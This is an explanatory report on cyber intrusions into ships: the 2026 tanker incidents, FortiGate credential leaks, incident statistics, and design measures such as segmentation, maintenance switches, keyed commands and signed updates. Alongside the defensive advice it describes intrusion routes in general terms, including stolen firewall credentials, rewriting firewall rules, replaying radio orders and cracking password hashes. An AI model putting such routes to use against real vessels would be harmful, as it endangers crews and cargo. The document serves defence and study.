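An online platform already connected to a ship's machinery could let an intruder reach it without having to find a route from the ship's office network. In March 2026 researchers disclosed a chain of flaws in SmartShipWeb, a platform that links shipboard equipment to users ashore. Ship Universe's *Digital Fog Moves Closer to the Engine Room* describes such a platform without naming it, and reports the researchers' claim that the flaws could have enabled remote control of propulsion, navigation, electrical power, ballast, steering and fire safety.

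If the claim is right, the flaws offered the third level of compromise, the ability to command. There is no public evidence that an intruder used them on a working ship. The strength of the claim also depends on how the researchers established control. Seeing a "start pump" button on a web page is weaker evidence than watching the pump start, because the controller aboard might refuse the order or the crew might have switched to local control.

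Account recovery, which lets users who have forgotten their password back in, is easy to get wrong on such a platform. Normally the platform sends a one-time code to the email address or phone number on file for that user, and anyone who enters the code can choose a new password. This is safe only if the code goes to the registered owner, is too long to guess, expires soon, and works only for that account.

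If the platform gets any of these wrong, a stranger may be able to set a new password for someone else's account and log in, however strong the old password was. A second proof of identity helps, unless the stranger can replace that through the same recovery process.

The harm then depends on what the account is allowed to do. If the platform checked permissions as loosely as DJI's server did, one engineer's account could give access to every connected ship.

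Many owners need such a platform only for readings like fuel use and engine temperature. If the ship has a one-way gateway that only sends data out, an intruder who got in through a flaw in account recovery could see those readings but not control the rudder. Owners who want remote maintenance also need a path for data back to the ship, which is harder to protect.

A flaw on the platform's own servers is at least quick to repair, because the company that runs them can fix the software for all its customers at once, without sending a technician to each ship.

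### Default passwords

A default password is the one a manufacturer sets on every unit before sale. If the owner never changes it, anyone with the manual may know it.

The most frequently quoted figure comes from the US Coast Guard, whose Cyber Protection Teams test the networks of ports, shipping companies and other maritime organisations. According to the Coast Guard's scorecard for 2024, default credentials were in use at 71 percent of organisations. MyCG, the service's news site, reported that teams found them on more than two thirds of missions that year. The two figures have different denominators, because a team can visit one organisation more than once. Neither measures the share of ships or passwords that were at their default setting.

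An organisation with 500 devices might count towards the 71 percent because of a single forgotten printer, or because every crane controller still had its original password. The risk is very different in the two cases. The scorecard also gives 71 percent as an unrelated figure, the yearly increase in attacks that used stolen credentials.

*High-tech boardings and old-school threats* (Murray, 2026) reports that the testing teams cracked 4,605 passwords in 2025. Of these, 28 (about 0.6 percent) belonged to privileged accounts or to accounts that software uses, but a tester may need only one privileged account to control a network.

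Pen Test Partners' *Fire detection system been pwned* describes a fire panel, the Consilium CS5000, whose owners cannot follow the advice to change default passwords because the password on its remote-viewing service is fixed. Anyone who knew the password and could reach the panel over a network could use all its features. The firm identified the flaw in December 2020, and in June 2025 the manufacturer promised an upgrade at each customer's next scheduled service. Until a panel is upgraded, its owner's best protection is to keep it on a network that outsiders and office computers cannot reach.

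### The Coast Guard's findings for 2025

U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command's *Cyber Command Releases Fifth Annual Cyber Trends and Insights* (2026) introduces the Coast Guard's June 2026 report on cyber security in ports and shipping during 2025. Organisations reported 42 incidents in 2025, up from 36 in 2024, according to Holt. These include incidents at ports and other shore facilities as well as on ships.

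Holt also reports that 62 percent of the Coast Guard's cyber missions in 2025 included OT, up from 46 percent. This is the share of missions in which the teams worked on OT, not the share in which intruders had reached it. Demand for such testing rose by 35 percent. It is hard to convert the percentage into a number of missions because Sivesind (2026), in *U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Report*, says that the report draws on 42 operations, while Holt gives 42 as the number of incidents. One of them may have confused the two.

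Phishing, in which a deceptive message tricks someone into revealing a password or opening a harmful file, contributed to about 18 of the 42 reported incidents (43 percent). Murray writes that the Coast Guard's testers got into operators' systems by phishing 53 percent of the time. Neither figure measures how far an intruder could have gone after getting in.

In the report's most encouraging case, Sivesind says that ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files until their owner pays, reached passenger cruise ships and encrypted the programs that run their hotel services, but that segmentation kept steering and propulsion safe. The intrusions got no further than IT systems, and nobody knows whether the criminals tried to go further, so the case is better evidence that separate networks contain spreading malware than that they stop a determined intruder.

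Coast Guard teams also boarded tankers of the "dark fleet", ships that carry oil outside the usual rules and often hide their movements. They found a program that steals passwords, equipment for sending false AIS positions, and commercial remote-access programs that accept connections when nobody is at the computer. NDTV reports that owners and operators used such programs to reach ship systems from anywhere in the world. An intruder with the owner's password could do the same without installing a RAT, and software that looks only for known malware might not raise an alarm.

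Detection tools also need careful setup. In 2025 the Coast Guard carried out seven missions against networks defended by AI security products. Murray writes that one well-configured product detected the simulated attack in 30 seconds, while badly configured ones detected nothing.

### What incident counts measure

CYTUR, a South Korean maritime security company, counted 408 maritime cyber incidents in 2024 and 828 in 2025, an increase that SC Media's *Smart shipping faces escalating cyber risks* gives as 103 percent. This does not mean that the danger of someone taking over a ship has doubled.

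CYTUR's total includes events as different as data theft, ransomware and floods of traffic that block a ship's satellite link. Some victims are ashore. In October 2025, ransomware struck Furuno, a Japanese maker of radar and electronic charts, and temporarily interfered with its updates and parts shipments. This could affect ships that need those updates, but the attackers had not entered a ship. A count can treat this attack and an attack on the communications of 64 ships as one incident each.

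CYTUR makes stronger claims. Ship Management International's *CYTUR warns of escalating cybersecurity attacks* reports CYTUR's view that intruders now frequently get from IT into ballast control and engine monitoring, and halt operations. The Maritime Executive's summary mentions remote control of ballast valves. If investigators confirmed that on a working ship, it would be an important case and at least the third level of compromise. But the summary doesn't name the ship or give a date, so outsiders can't check what the intruder commanded or whether the crew could have stopped it.

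The company collects its figures with its own monitoring product. If such a product covers more ships or criminal forums in its second year, it will find more incidents even if the underlying rate stays the same. Companies that sell protection also have a commercial reason to define an incident broadly.

ThreatBeat's *Maritime industry hit by more AI-assisted cyberattacks, unprecedented attack speed* reports figures for the second half of 2024 from a centre that monitored 1,998 vessels. The figures depend heavily on the definition used.

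| What is counted | Total in six months | Average per vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Security events | 30 billion | About 15 million |
| Alerts | 700,000 | About 350 |
| Major incidents | 53 | About 1 for every 38 vessels |

All three rows describe the same ships over the same six months. A company could truthfully report either 700,000 alerts or 53 major incidents, but neither number measures how many intruders could move a rudder.

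Official counts avoid the commercial motive but have other weaknesses. In February 2025 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the Coast Guard ensure its incident data were accurate. The Coast Guard agreed and began to change its procedures, and GAO (2025) lists the recommendation as partially addressed. A new duty to report incidents also took effect in July 2025, so some of the rise from 36 to 42 may come from better reporting. The rise could also be chance. If incidents occur independently at a steady average of 39 a year, the yearly count will typically vary by about six either way, the square root of 39.

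A count of cases would help designers if it recorded the highest level of compromise in each one, the machine involved, how long the intruder could command it, and how the crew regained control.

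## August to December 2026: intrusions on tankers at sea

In August 2026 investigators from the US Coast Guard and the FBI boarded two tankers to look for computer intrusions, and unnamed officials later said that hackers had reached the propulsion system of one. The United States was at war with Iran, and Iranian news agencies reported the first case before any US agency did. As of early December, no one had publicly proved that an outsider had commanded machinery on either ship, or who was responsible.

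### The *VL Prosperity*

The *VL Prosperity*, a 333-metre Liberian-flagged oil tanker, left the Sidi Kerir terminal in Egypt on 1 August for Galveston, Texas, with about 2.3 million barrels of crude oil. According to CBS News' *Coast Guard and FBI boarded 2 energy tankers due to cyberattacks*, US officials say the ship slowed near the Strait of Gibraltar around the time of the attack.

On 20 August Iran's Mehr News Agency reported that hackers had attacked the ship in the strait on 7 August. Tasnim, an agency with reported links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, ran a similar story the same day, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG and FBI Investigate Cyberattacks on US-Bound Tankers*. Both agencies said the ship had lost communications for 30 hours. They cited an unnamed crew member, who said the intruders had entered the engine-room systems, reduced the engine's cooling flow, increased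 its speed, and disabled the fuel and engine-oil tank.

Some reporting from outside Iran supports the claim that the tanker lost communications. Bloomberg reports that investigators boarded the tanker after it lost communications, and a US official told NPR about an extended blackout on at least one ship, which the official did not name. Only the Iranian reports give the figure of 30 hours. A tanker travelling at 12 knots covers 360 nautical miles in that time.

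The claims about the engine are harder to judge. Rob Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, told CBS News that the details were very realistic, but anyone who knows marine engines could have invented them. The ship's slowdown is also inconclusive. A faster engine should have sped the ship up, while a loss of fuel, or an automatic cut in power after the cooling failed, would have slowed it down. But officers also slow down in heavy traffic, and about 300 vessels a day use the strait, according to Gibraltar Chronicle's *US investigates alleged cyberattacks on tankers in Strait of Gibraltar*. The engine's alarm log and temperature records would be much better evidence, but nobody has published them.

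On 21 August a team boarded the tanker and stayed for four days. The team included Coast Guard law enforcement officers, a vessel inspector, and cyber specialists from the Coast Guard and the FBI. The Coast Guard cited signs that foreign hackers had compromised the ship's network, in a statement quoted in *Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker after attack by ‘foreign cyber actors’* (Greig, 2026). It confirmed the boarding only on 15 September, after journalists asked about it, according to UNN's *In the United States, the military and the FBI boarded an oil*.

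Accounts differ on who alerted the Coast Guard. Rear Admiral Amy Grable, who leads Coast Guard Cyber Command, said other agencies had alerted her teams. TechRadar's *FBI confirms two Texas-bound oil tankers hit by hackers who disabled coms* reports that the ship asked for help about three days before it was due in port. Despite the duty to report incidents, the crew may have told nobody before then, in which case the Coast Guard lost two weeks it could have used to prepare.

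Grable told CBS News on the record that the team found malicious cyber activity aboard, but she did not specify which systems it had affected. She also said the team found no evidence that the ship was unsafe to navigate when they boarded. This suggests the ship was safe to navigate on 21 August, but it does not rule out a brief disturbance of the engine two weeks earlier.

On 5 October, unnamed US officials made the strongest American claim, telling Bloomberg that investigators had found evidence of temporary access to the propulsion system. It was unclear how long the access lasted or what the hackers could have controlled. The Coast Guard declined to comment.

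Bloomberg's report does not confirm the Iranian one, although both concern the engine. Bloomberg says the breach happened while the ship was approaching Texas, but the Iranian agencies say the breach they describe happened at Gibraltar, across the Atlantic. The intruders may have kept their access during the crossing or regained it later, or one of the accounts may be imprecise. An opinion piece in The Maritime Executive says that claims of access to propulsion come only from Iranian state media. The piece overlooks these officials, but no agency has confirmed the access on the record.

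The ship's manager said US authorities had screened the tanker and cleared it for normal operations, according to the Gibraltar Chronicle. The tanker was still at anchor off Galveston on 5 October, but this does not by itself mean it was damaged, because tankers also wait at anchor for commercial reasons.

### The *Kohaku*

On 24 August the Coast Guard and FBI boarded a second tanker in the Gulf of Mexico. They cited indications that intruders had compromised its network too. The agencies have not named the ship, but press reports identify it as the *Kohaku*, a 227-metre carrier of liquefied petroleum gas that flies the Marshall Islands flag.

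TechRadar's headline attributes disabled communications and overdriven engines to both tankers, but the Iranian claims in the article concern only the *VL Prosperity*. Reports also differ on whether the second ship was coming to Texas to load gas (TechRadar) or was already carrying some (Gibraltar Chronicle). The second ship was back in the Mediterranean in September, so whatever the team found did not keep it out of service for long.

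### The *Vivit Africa*

The *Vivit Africa LNG* had loaded liquefied natural gas in Louisiana and was nearing Italy in early September when its crew suddenly lost access to some of the ship's internal control systems. The crew reported a suspected cyber attack to Korean Register, the ship's classification society, according to unnamed people cited in gCaptain's *Another Tanker Suffers Failure as Crew Suspect Cyber Attack* (2026).

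Captain Roberto D'Arrigo of the Italian Coast Guard gave a plainer account, saying that the master had reported a malfunction in the cargo monitoring systems and needed the company's technicians. The cause was still unidentified. The coast guard station at Chioggia told other vessels to keep their distance, only as a navigational precaution.

These versions are compatible, although *Third tanker in a month hit by a suspected cyber incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) centres on the difference between them. A crew who lose their cargo screens see the same thing whether the cause is an intruder, a failed server or a faulty software update. The master could reasonably have told the coast guard about the malfunction and the classification society about the suspected intrusion.

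The ship waited off Italy without unloading, and on 16 September it turned back towards Algeciras in Spain. Losing the cargo readings may have been enough to prevent the delivery. Cybersecurity360's *Cyber attacchi alle navi* explains that the ship and terminal need reliable information about the cargo before authorising unloading. Liquefied natural gas is kept at about minus 162 degrees Celsius, and heat leaking into the tanks constantly turns some of it back into gas. The crew have to burn this gas, liquefy it again or otherwise remove it, or the pressure rises.

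According to Mondaq, crew members alleged that in the Strait of Gibraltar, intruders temporarily gained access to steam pressure and safety valve systems, then compromised the systems that control tank pressure and handle the evaporating gas. Nobody has verified this more alarming account. If it is true, the intruders could have both raised the pressure and hidden it from the crew, although a spring-loaded relief valve would still have opened. The Italian statement mentions only the monitoring systems. Kongsberg Maritime, which supplied some of the ship's equipment, said in September that it was too early to draw conclusions about the cause.

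### The suspected route through the firewall

US officials think the intruders entered many of the ships through FortiGate firewalls from the American company Fortinet. A firewall controls which traffic can pass between networks. A FortiGate can also serve as the gateway for a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that lets someone ashore use the ship's network as if they were aboard.

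On 4 September the U.S. Coast Guard and FBI published an alert, *Fortinet FortiGate Vulnerabilities* (2026). They had seen hackers working for governments exploit FortiGate devices on ships and at shore facilities, but they named no ship or country.

Some intruders log in with a real password. On 18 June, 50 days before the alleged attack on the *VL Prosperity*, CISA (2026) warned about FortiBleed, a leak of credentials for about 74,000 Fortinet devices. A stolen password can still work after a software patch, so the owner has to change it. CISA also told owners to end all open sessions, because an intruder who has already logged in may stay connected after the password is changed.

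The U.S. Coast Guard and FBI say that intruders also exploited known software flaws to gain more privileges, move to other systems and keep their access. The official who spoke to NPR said that they used known flaws to break in as well. An owner who resets every password but doesn't patch the software has therefore closed only one of the two routes in.

The way a device stores its passwords matters too. It should store a hash, a number calculated from the password, so that a thief who copies the stored data does not get the password itself. But the thief can calculate the hashes of many guesses and look for a match. Suppose the password is eight random lowercase letters and the thief can calculate a billion simple hashes a second:

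possible passwords = 26⁸ ≈ 209 billion

time to try them all = 209 billion / 1 billion per second ≈ 3.5 minutes

If the device repeats the calculation 100,000 times for each password, the same search takes about 242 days. CISA told owners to switch to this slower kind of password storage. According to Cybersecurity360, the FBI and the US Secret Service issued a notice on 6 October that blamed part of the problem on an older, faster method. They cited a count of more than 86,600 compromised devices in 194 countries.

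A second proof of identity helps even if the thief already has the password, whereas slower hashes don't. The U.S. Coast Guard and FBI advise owners to require one from every VPN user and administrator. They also advise looking for accounts that nobody recognises. An intruder may have created one, and it would still work after everyone else changed their passwords.

None of this proves how intruders entered any particular ship. Cybersecurity360 points out that nobody has publicly linked FortiBleed to all the incidents, and that finding a Fortinet device aboard is not enough to establish that link.

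### Why one firewall is weak

Lee told CBS News that on many ships only one firewall may separate the satellite link from a network shared by navigation, propulsion, ballast and steering. If the firewall also lets remote users log in, its login page has to accept outside connections, so someone with a stolen password can try the password from anywhere. MyCG recommends restricting login pages that the public can reach and segmenting the network behind them.

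The firewall also enforces the rules about who may connect to what, and an intruder who logs in as its administrator can rewrite them. Once he reaches a controller that uses a protocol such as Modbus, the controller may accept his commands without another login.

The table shows what an intruder could reach with the administrator password for the outer firewall in four simplified layouts.

| Layout | What the intruder can reach |
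|---|---|
| One firewall in front of a shared network | Everything on the network, including controllers |
| One firewall that also separates IT from OT | IT at once, and OT after changing a rule |
| A second firewall in front of OT, with the same password | IT at once, and OT after logging in again |
| A second firewall with its own accounts, which only people aboard can manage | IT at once, and OT only through a permitted connection or another successful attack |

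In the third layout, one leaked password opens both firewalls. Two firewalls of the same model can also share a software flaw, so the fourth layout is safer if the inner firewall comes from a different manufacturer or the owner patches both quickly.

Lee worries that AI will make it easier to break through the outer firewall. This is another reason not to rely on it, since an owner cannot count on patching every flaw before an intruder finds it.

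### The investigation of up to 50 ships

The Straits Times reported that in September US agencies were tracking cyber threats against nearly 20 ships around the world. The Coast Guard asked for advance notice if any of the ships planned to enter a US port. On 24 November NPR reported intelligence suggesting that hackers had recently compromised up to 50 commercial ships. The Wall Street Journal had published the first account a day earlier.

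These figures do not show that the number of compromised ships more than doubled, because an agency may track a threat against a ship that intruders have not compromised, and "up to 50" is a maximum. Cybersecurity360 describes the 50 ships as possible targets and notes that Reuters could not independently verify the Journal's report.

On some ships, according to NPR, people aboard became suspicious when their email malfunctioned or they could not log in. These symptoms point to IT problems, but ordinary faults can also cause them. The official who described intruders crossing into OT said the intruders "could have" affected propulsion, steering, navigation and cargo systems. That might mean the controllers would have accepted the intruders' commands, or only that the intruders had reached the same network as the controllers. The official gave no example that would show which was meant.

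Other officials described the incidents as less serious. One at CISA said that hackers did not appear to have taken control of the ships they targeted in late August, according to The Straits Times. TechRadar's *Cyberattacks against tankers are on the rise* reports that the Coast Guard had helped at least four ships by the time of the November reports. An official in the Trump administration called four incidents relatively minor disruptions that did not significantly affect operations.

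The last column of the table shows which of the five levels of compromise each main claim would reach if it were true.

| Claim | Source | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious activity aboard the *VL Prosperity* | Grable, on the record | At least entry to IT |
| Compromise of the second tanker's network | Coast Guard and FBI statement, citing "indications" | At least entry to IT |
| Temporary access to the *VL Prosperity*'s propulsion system | Unnamed US officials, to Bloomberg | Reach into OT |
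| Intruders crossed from IT to OT on ships under investigation | Unnamed US official, to NPR | Reach into OT, perhaps ability to command |
| An attack shut the *Vivit Africa*'s crew out of some control systems | The crew's suspicion, from unnamed people cited by gCaptain | Reach into OT |
| Intruders compromised the *Vivit Africa*'s tank pressure control | Unverified crew accounts, in Mondaq | Ability to command, perhaps physical effect |
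| Intruders reduced the *VL Prosperity*'s engine cooling and increased its speed | Unnamed crew member, in Iranian state media | Physical effect |

The evidence gets weaker as the claims get more serious. Officials have made only the least serious claims on the record, and the claims of physical effects rest on unconfirmed accounts from anonymous crew members.

As reported, none of the claims amounts to a takeover. The closest is the unverified story about the *Vivit Africa*, in which intruders got into the pressure controls and the crew could not get into some of their systems. That would be a takeover of the pressure controls only if the intruders kept commanding them and the crew could not stop them by hand.

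### Threats and responsibility

Iran is a leading suspect, but responsibility is unproven. According to TechRadar, the administration official said investigators had found no proof that Iran was behind the attacks, and US authorities were also considering Russia. Neither government had immediately commented.

Much of the suspicion of Iran comes from threats. IBTimes UK's *Iran Suspected of Hacking 50 Oil and Gas Ships* reports that the *VL Prosperity* and the *Kohaku* received bomb threats. A message on a Russian-language Telegram channel accused the *VL Prosperity* of illegally carrying Saudi oil to the United States and supporting American and Israeli interests. TechRadar describes a ransom note to the ship's captain that threatened a "planned execution". One European shipowner said two of its officers had received violent threats during deliveries from Louisiana to the Mediterranean. Some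 ships reportedly received warnings in Farsi.

These messages are weak evidence of who entered the ships' networks. Anyone can write in Farsi or post in Russian, and ship-tracking data shows which tankers are heading for Texas. A person with no access to a ship could therefore read about an intrusion and send a threat to exploit it. A note that included a file from the ship's computers would be stronger evidence that its author was the intruder.

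It is more notable that the Iranian agency Mehr named the *VL Prosperity* weeks before the Coast Guard acknowledged any boarding. But Mehr said its source was a crew member, who could have told a journalist about a breakdown without knowing the attackers. Quinton DuBose, a former Coast Guard cyber official, told CBS News that hackers linked to Iran are often quick to exaggerate their influence. On 24 August Tasnim, another Iranian agency, said no American vessel was safe any more, although the ship in its story flies the Liberian flag and has a South Korean manager.

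Grable said investigators compare an intruder's methods with those of known groups. The leaked passwords make this harder, because many unrelated groups could use the same list to enter the same kind of device. What they do afterwards, such as which programs they install, may be more distinctive. It is also unclear whether the intrusions are part of a single campaign. In September Antonio Cassidy of CyberOwl, the ship-monitoring company, said he had seen no sign of a broader campaign against tankers, although incidents on ships had risen sharply in the first half of the year, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times.

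### The dispute over remote hijacking

CBS News asked Grable whether access to a ship's computers could amount to a form of remote hijacking. She said this was a good way to describe the risk and that it was a concern. She also thought an attacker might not need much skill to get from a computer network to the machinery, because malicious code is available to anyone who looks for it. Lee agreed that the concern was realistic if an attacker had a foothold, and said someone might even run a ship aground.

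DuBose was more sceptical. He said ships are so complicated that he would be cautious about claiming somebody could just take control of one. He thinks an attacker is more likely to disrupt one or more important systems until the ship becomes unsafe to handle.

DuBose and Lee disagree less than the word "hijacking" suggests. A loaded supertanker can take several kilometres to stop, so an intruder who cuts its power in a narrow channel might run it aground without ever steering it. The disruption DuBose describes could therefore cause the grounding Lee fears. Taking the ship to a place the attacker chooses is much harder, for the reasons given by Tierney, the ship security tester.

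On that narrower question, DuBose has the better argument so far, because no report from these months describes an outsider holding a tanker on a course against its crew's wishes. The incidents are much less reassuring about disruption. The *Vivit Africa* failed to deliver its cargo after losing access to some of its systems, and an intruder who could cause the same fault deliberately could stop a delivery without steering the ship.

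Svante Einarsson, head of cyber security at the ship advisory firm DNV, told Bloomberg that most vessels can fall back on other systems and keep operating. Investigators have not said whether the *VL Prosperity*'s crew had to do this. If the engine changed speed and the crew corrected it from the local controls, the intrusion had a physical effect, and it could have been a takeover if those controls had also failed.

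## What a design that resists takeover needs

The FortiBleed leak gave strangers working credentials for tens of thousands of firewalls, so designers should plan for an intruder who logs in with valid credentials. For example, a ship that supplies offshore platforms might have an autopilot, a computer-controlled deck crane, and a small uncrewed boat that it launches to inspect the platforms. An intruder ashore might steal the password that the crane maker's technicians use for remote maintenance.

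The intruder wants to move the crane and, if possible, reach the rudder and the boat too. The table shows what should stop him at each level of compromise and what still protects the ship if that barrier fails.

| Level | Barrier | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to IT | A second proof of identity | The link from the maintenance gateway to the crane is off |
| Reach into OT | A switch aboard that turns on the maintenance link | He can reach the crane's network, but not the steering gear or the boat |
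| Ability to command | Limited rights, keyed commands and signed updates | The crane's load limiter and the operator's pedal work without its controller |
| Physical effect | The load limiter and the pedal | The crew can disconnect the network and work the crane by hand |
| Takeover | Local control | The crew can cut the crane's power, and its brakes hold the load |

These barriers must not share a weakness. If the login page, the maintenance switch and the rules about permitted messages were all software on one gateway, a single flaw could defeat all three.

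### A short list of permitted messages

If we leave out the engines for simplicity, the ship has six zones: the satellite link and office, the bridge, the steering gear, the crane, the boat's control station, and the maintenance gateway. Each zone could send messages to the other five, which makes 6 × 5 = 30 possible routes, but the ship needs only nine of them.

| Route | Permitted messages |
|---|---|
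| Bridge to steering gear | Rudder orders of up to 35 degrees either way |
| Steering gear to bridge | Rudder angle and alarms |
| Bridge to boat station | The ship's position and heading |
| Boat station to bridge | The boat's position and alarms |
| Satellite link to maintenance gateway | A technician's login and requests |
| Maintenance gateway to satellite link | Replies to the technician |
| Maintenance gateway to crane | Requests for readings, and signed updates |
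| Crane to maintenance gateway | Readings and fault codes |
| Bridge to satellite link | Readings for the owner, through a one-way gateway |

The other 21 routes stay closed, as IACS's *UR E26* (2022) requires, so an intruder who reaches the crane's network has no permitted route to the rudder or the boat.

An ordinary firewall may not be able to enforce this list. If it checks only which devices are communicating, it can't distinguish a request to read the crane's load from an order to change its load limit. The boundary device has to read the message itself. A stricter design takes the number out of a rudder order, checks that it is between 0 and 35, discards the original message and writes a new one with that number, so a malformed message never reaches the steering gear.

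IACS also accepts a much simpler kind of boundary, the relay contact, which can only be open or closed. If the bridge needs to stop the crane while the ship manoeuvres, one contact is enough, and an intruder could use it only to stop the crane or let it run.

Segmentation is among the best-supported practices here. It kept ransomware away from the steering and propulsion of cruise ships in 2025, and a similar division inside the HACMS aircraft's computers contained skilled attackers. It is more likely to fail because of careless cabling than skilled attack, as on the container ship where someone had connected a cargo system to the business network. E26 therefore requires owners to block spare network sockets except during supervised work.

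Like the steering gear's limit switches, the list cannot judge whether a permitted order is sensible.

### Remote maintenance

The supply ship's maintenance switch is in the engine control room. When the chief engineer turns it, the switch physically connects the gateway to the crane's network, and a timer disconnects them after two hours. If the crane needs six remote sessions a year, the link is on for 12 hours a year, or about 0.14 percent of the time.

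An intruder who tries the password at a random moment will almost certainly find the link off, but one who reads the ship's email may know when the next session is due. iTrust, SUTD advises crews to confirm a supplier's remote session, for example by phone, before allowing access to a satellite terminal. The same check would suit the crane, provided the engineer calls a number from the ship's own records and not one from the email.

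A timer could cut the connection halfway through an update, so the crane's controller should keep its old software until it has received and checked a complete copy of the new version.

The log should record who connected, when, and what they changed, so that a change such as raising the crane's load limit from 15 to 30 tonnes at three in the morning would be hard to overlook. IACS's *UR E27* (2022) requires equipment to time-stamp its records of logins, configuration changes and lost communications. If the logging fails, essential functions must continue. The ship should also copy the log to a place where the maintenance account cannot erase it.

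A switch does not protect against a technician who comes aboard. Raymaker, Pickren and colleagues (2025), in *A Sea of Cyber Threats*, interviewed 21 ship's officers, and 11 were worried about outsiders with physical access to equipment. One officer said that contractors had asked him to put their USB drives into printers, and that "we have to trust them". E26 calls for restrictions on visitors, such as supervision. E27 accepts blocked USB ports, including ones filled with silicone.

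The owner should run a drill to see whether a busy engineer will grant remote access to the wrong caller, because the surveyor's test of remote access before delivery doesn't cover this.

### Accounts and emergency access

Shared passwords make the log less useful and are a nuisance aboard. If 12 people on the supply ship share a login and each leaves the ship twice a year, the ship would have to change the password 24 times a year to keep former crew out. Eight of the officers in the study by Raymaker and colleagues had trouble with practices such as password changes, and one described crews taping printed passwords under keyboards.

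If each person has their own account, an officer can disable it when that person leaves, and nobody else has to learn a new password. The second proof of identity should work without a phone signal or internet connection. A small hardware key that the user plugs in is more dependable at sea than a code sent by text message.

In the example, the intruder has a technician's password but not the technician's hardware key, so he should get no further than the login page. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Proper Implementation of Multi-Factor Authentication* (2025) describes three intrusions where this protection was missing. In two, intruders entered employees' email accounts and used them to send phishing messages to colleagues and suppliers. In the third, company policy required a second factor, but nobody had set it up properly on a new laptop. The Coast Guard thinks multi-factor authentication would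 probably have prevented all three. None of the cases involved machinery, so they are evidence only about break-ins to IT systems. Trying to log in to every device with only a password is a simple way to find gaps like the one on the laptop.

Strict logins may lock out the crew in an emergency. IACS addresses this risk in E27, which forbids security measures that cause a loss of control, monitoring or safety functions. On the supply ship, the wheel, the crane's stop button and the boat's recall button should work without a login, but changing the crane's load limits should require one. An idle screen can lock its settings pages while still showing its readings.

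Limits on wrong guesses need similar care. iTrust, SUTD suggests blocking access to the ship's business computer after about five failed attempts. On an engine console, an intruder could exploit this rule by guessing wrongly on purpose, which would shut the engineers out. A ten-minute pause that applies only to remote logins avoids the problem:

5 guesses × 6 pauses an hour × 24 hours = 720 guesses a day

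That is far too few guesses to find a good password, and an engineer at the console can still log in. The ship can also keep an emergency password in a sealed envelope. This password should work only at the machine itself and set off an alarm when someone uses it.

### Commands that an intruder cannot reuse

The boat takes its orders by radio, so an outsider can record them without entering any network. A keyed tag prevents him from altering an order, but he could still resend a recorded one because its tag remains valid.

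The control station therefore adds a counter and an expiry time to each order before it calculates the tag. The counter goes up with every order. Suppose the station orders the boat ahead at 3 metres a second, with counter 4,182 and an expiry time two seconds later. The boat obeys only if the tag is correct, the counter is higher than the one in the last order it accepted, and the order has not expired.

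| What reaches the boat | Tag | Counter | Expiry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The genuine order | Correct | New | Valid | Obeys |
| The order with its speed changed | Wrong | New | Valid | Discards |
| A copy sent one second later | Correct | Already used | Valid | Discards |
| An order that the intruder blocked and sent on after five minutes | Correct | New | Expired | Discards |

The last row shows why a counter alone is not enough. If the boat never received the original order and has accepted no later one, the counter still looks new. Without an expiry time, the intruder could save an order to move forward and send it when the boat was facing a platform.

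The counter must be large enough to last. At ten orders a second, a 16-bit counter runs out in less than two hours, while a 32-bit counter lasts more than 13 years:

2³² / 10 per second ≈ 429 million seconds ≈ 13.6 years

The boat also has to keep its last counter value through a power failure, or it will accept old, unexpired orders when it restarts.

Expiry times depend on accurate clocks. Suppose the boat's clock gains 20 parts per million:

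0.00002 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 seconds a day

After just over a day, the boat would reject genuine orders that expire after two seconds. The crew should set the boat's clock from the ship's before each launch. The boat should not rely on GPS time alone, because a spoofer can falsify that too.

A similar defence kept the HACMS red team from breaking into a quadcopter by radio, and encryption did not noticeably slow the surgical robot. These results apply fairly well to the boat's radio link, but less well to old serial cables, where a message may have no room for a tag. iTrust, SUTD warns that an intruder who tampers with messages on such cables could change an engine's fuel injection or suppress its alarms.

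Keyed commands also protect the crane. The operator's cab sends movement orders and holds the key. The maintenance gateway has no copy, so the intruder in the example can read fault codes but cannot produce a valid order to lift. If he breaks into the cab's computer, the tag no longer stops him.

### Replacing keys at sea

Each machine needs its own key. If the boat, the autopilot and the crane shared one, a thief who captured the boat might extract the key and use it against the other two.

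The owner can put spare keys on a small hardware device and give it to the master to lock in the safe. To replace the boat's key, an engineer plugs the device into the control station and then into the boat while it is on deck. The boat erases the old key only after it receives a correct test order that uses the new one. Otherwise, a mistake could leave the station and the boat with different keys, and the boat would reject every order.

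The autopilot's key is harder to change because the ship is using it. The crew should change it in open water with someone steering by hand, so that if the change fails, the ship loses its autopilot for a while but not its steering.

Nobody can plug a device into a boat at sea, so the boat should have a spare key aboard before it leaves. The spare should authorise only a return to the ship, which limits what a thief could do with it.

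### Signed updates and equipment that cannot be patched

The intruder in the example could try to replace the crane's software with his own. To prevent this, the maker signs each update with a private key, and the crane's controller checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to create signatures. The stolen password might let the intruder send a file to the controller, but the controller would not install it without a valid signature.

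An update with a valid signature can still be unsafe, because an intruder could send an old version that the maker signed and that has a known flaw. The controller should therefore refuse to go back to an earlier version unless someone turns a key at the crane. The crew needs that exception in case a new version doesn't work.

Settings need protection too. Raising a load limit can be as dangerous as replacing the program, and it may not require an update.

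The maker must also keep its private key away from ships and technicians' laptops. The signing credentials for later Triconex safety controllers were exposed on the engineers' workstation, which illustrates the design risk but doesn't show how well signed updates work at sea. If someone steals the key, the remaining safeguard is the chief engineer, who should accept an update only when the maker confirms it by phone and the crane is carrying no load.

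Many older cranes cannot check an update's signature, and their makers may no longer issue patches. IACS allows a substitute when equipment falls short of a requirement, provided the substitute protects against the same threats, is equally strong, adds no greater risk, and is not something the rules already demand. These conditions are also a useful guide for older ships that the rules don't cover. A switch at the crane that physically prevents reprogramming is a good substitute for signed updates. Unplugging the crane from the network is better still if the owner can manage without remote maintenance.

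### One-way gateways

Thirteen of the 21 officers in the study by Raymaker and colleagues were worried about equipment that people monitor from ashore, such as engines. A one-way gateway addresses that worry by letting data out but not in. It has a light source on the ship's side of an optical fibre and only a light sensor on the other, so it can't send anything back.

Because the receiver cannot confirm that a reading arrived, the gateway sends each one several times. If 1 percent of messages go missing at random, the chance of losing all three copies is:

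0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in a million

Losses often come in bursts, so the gateway should spread the copies over several seconds and number them to let the owner see any gaps.

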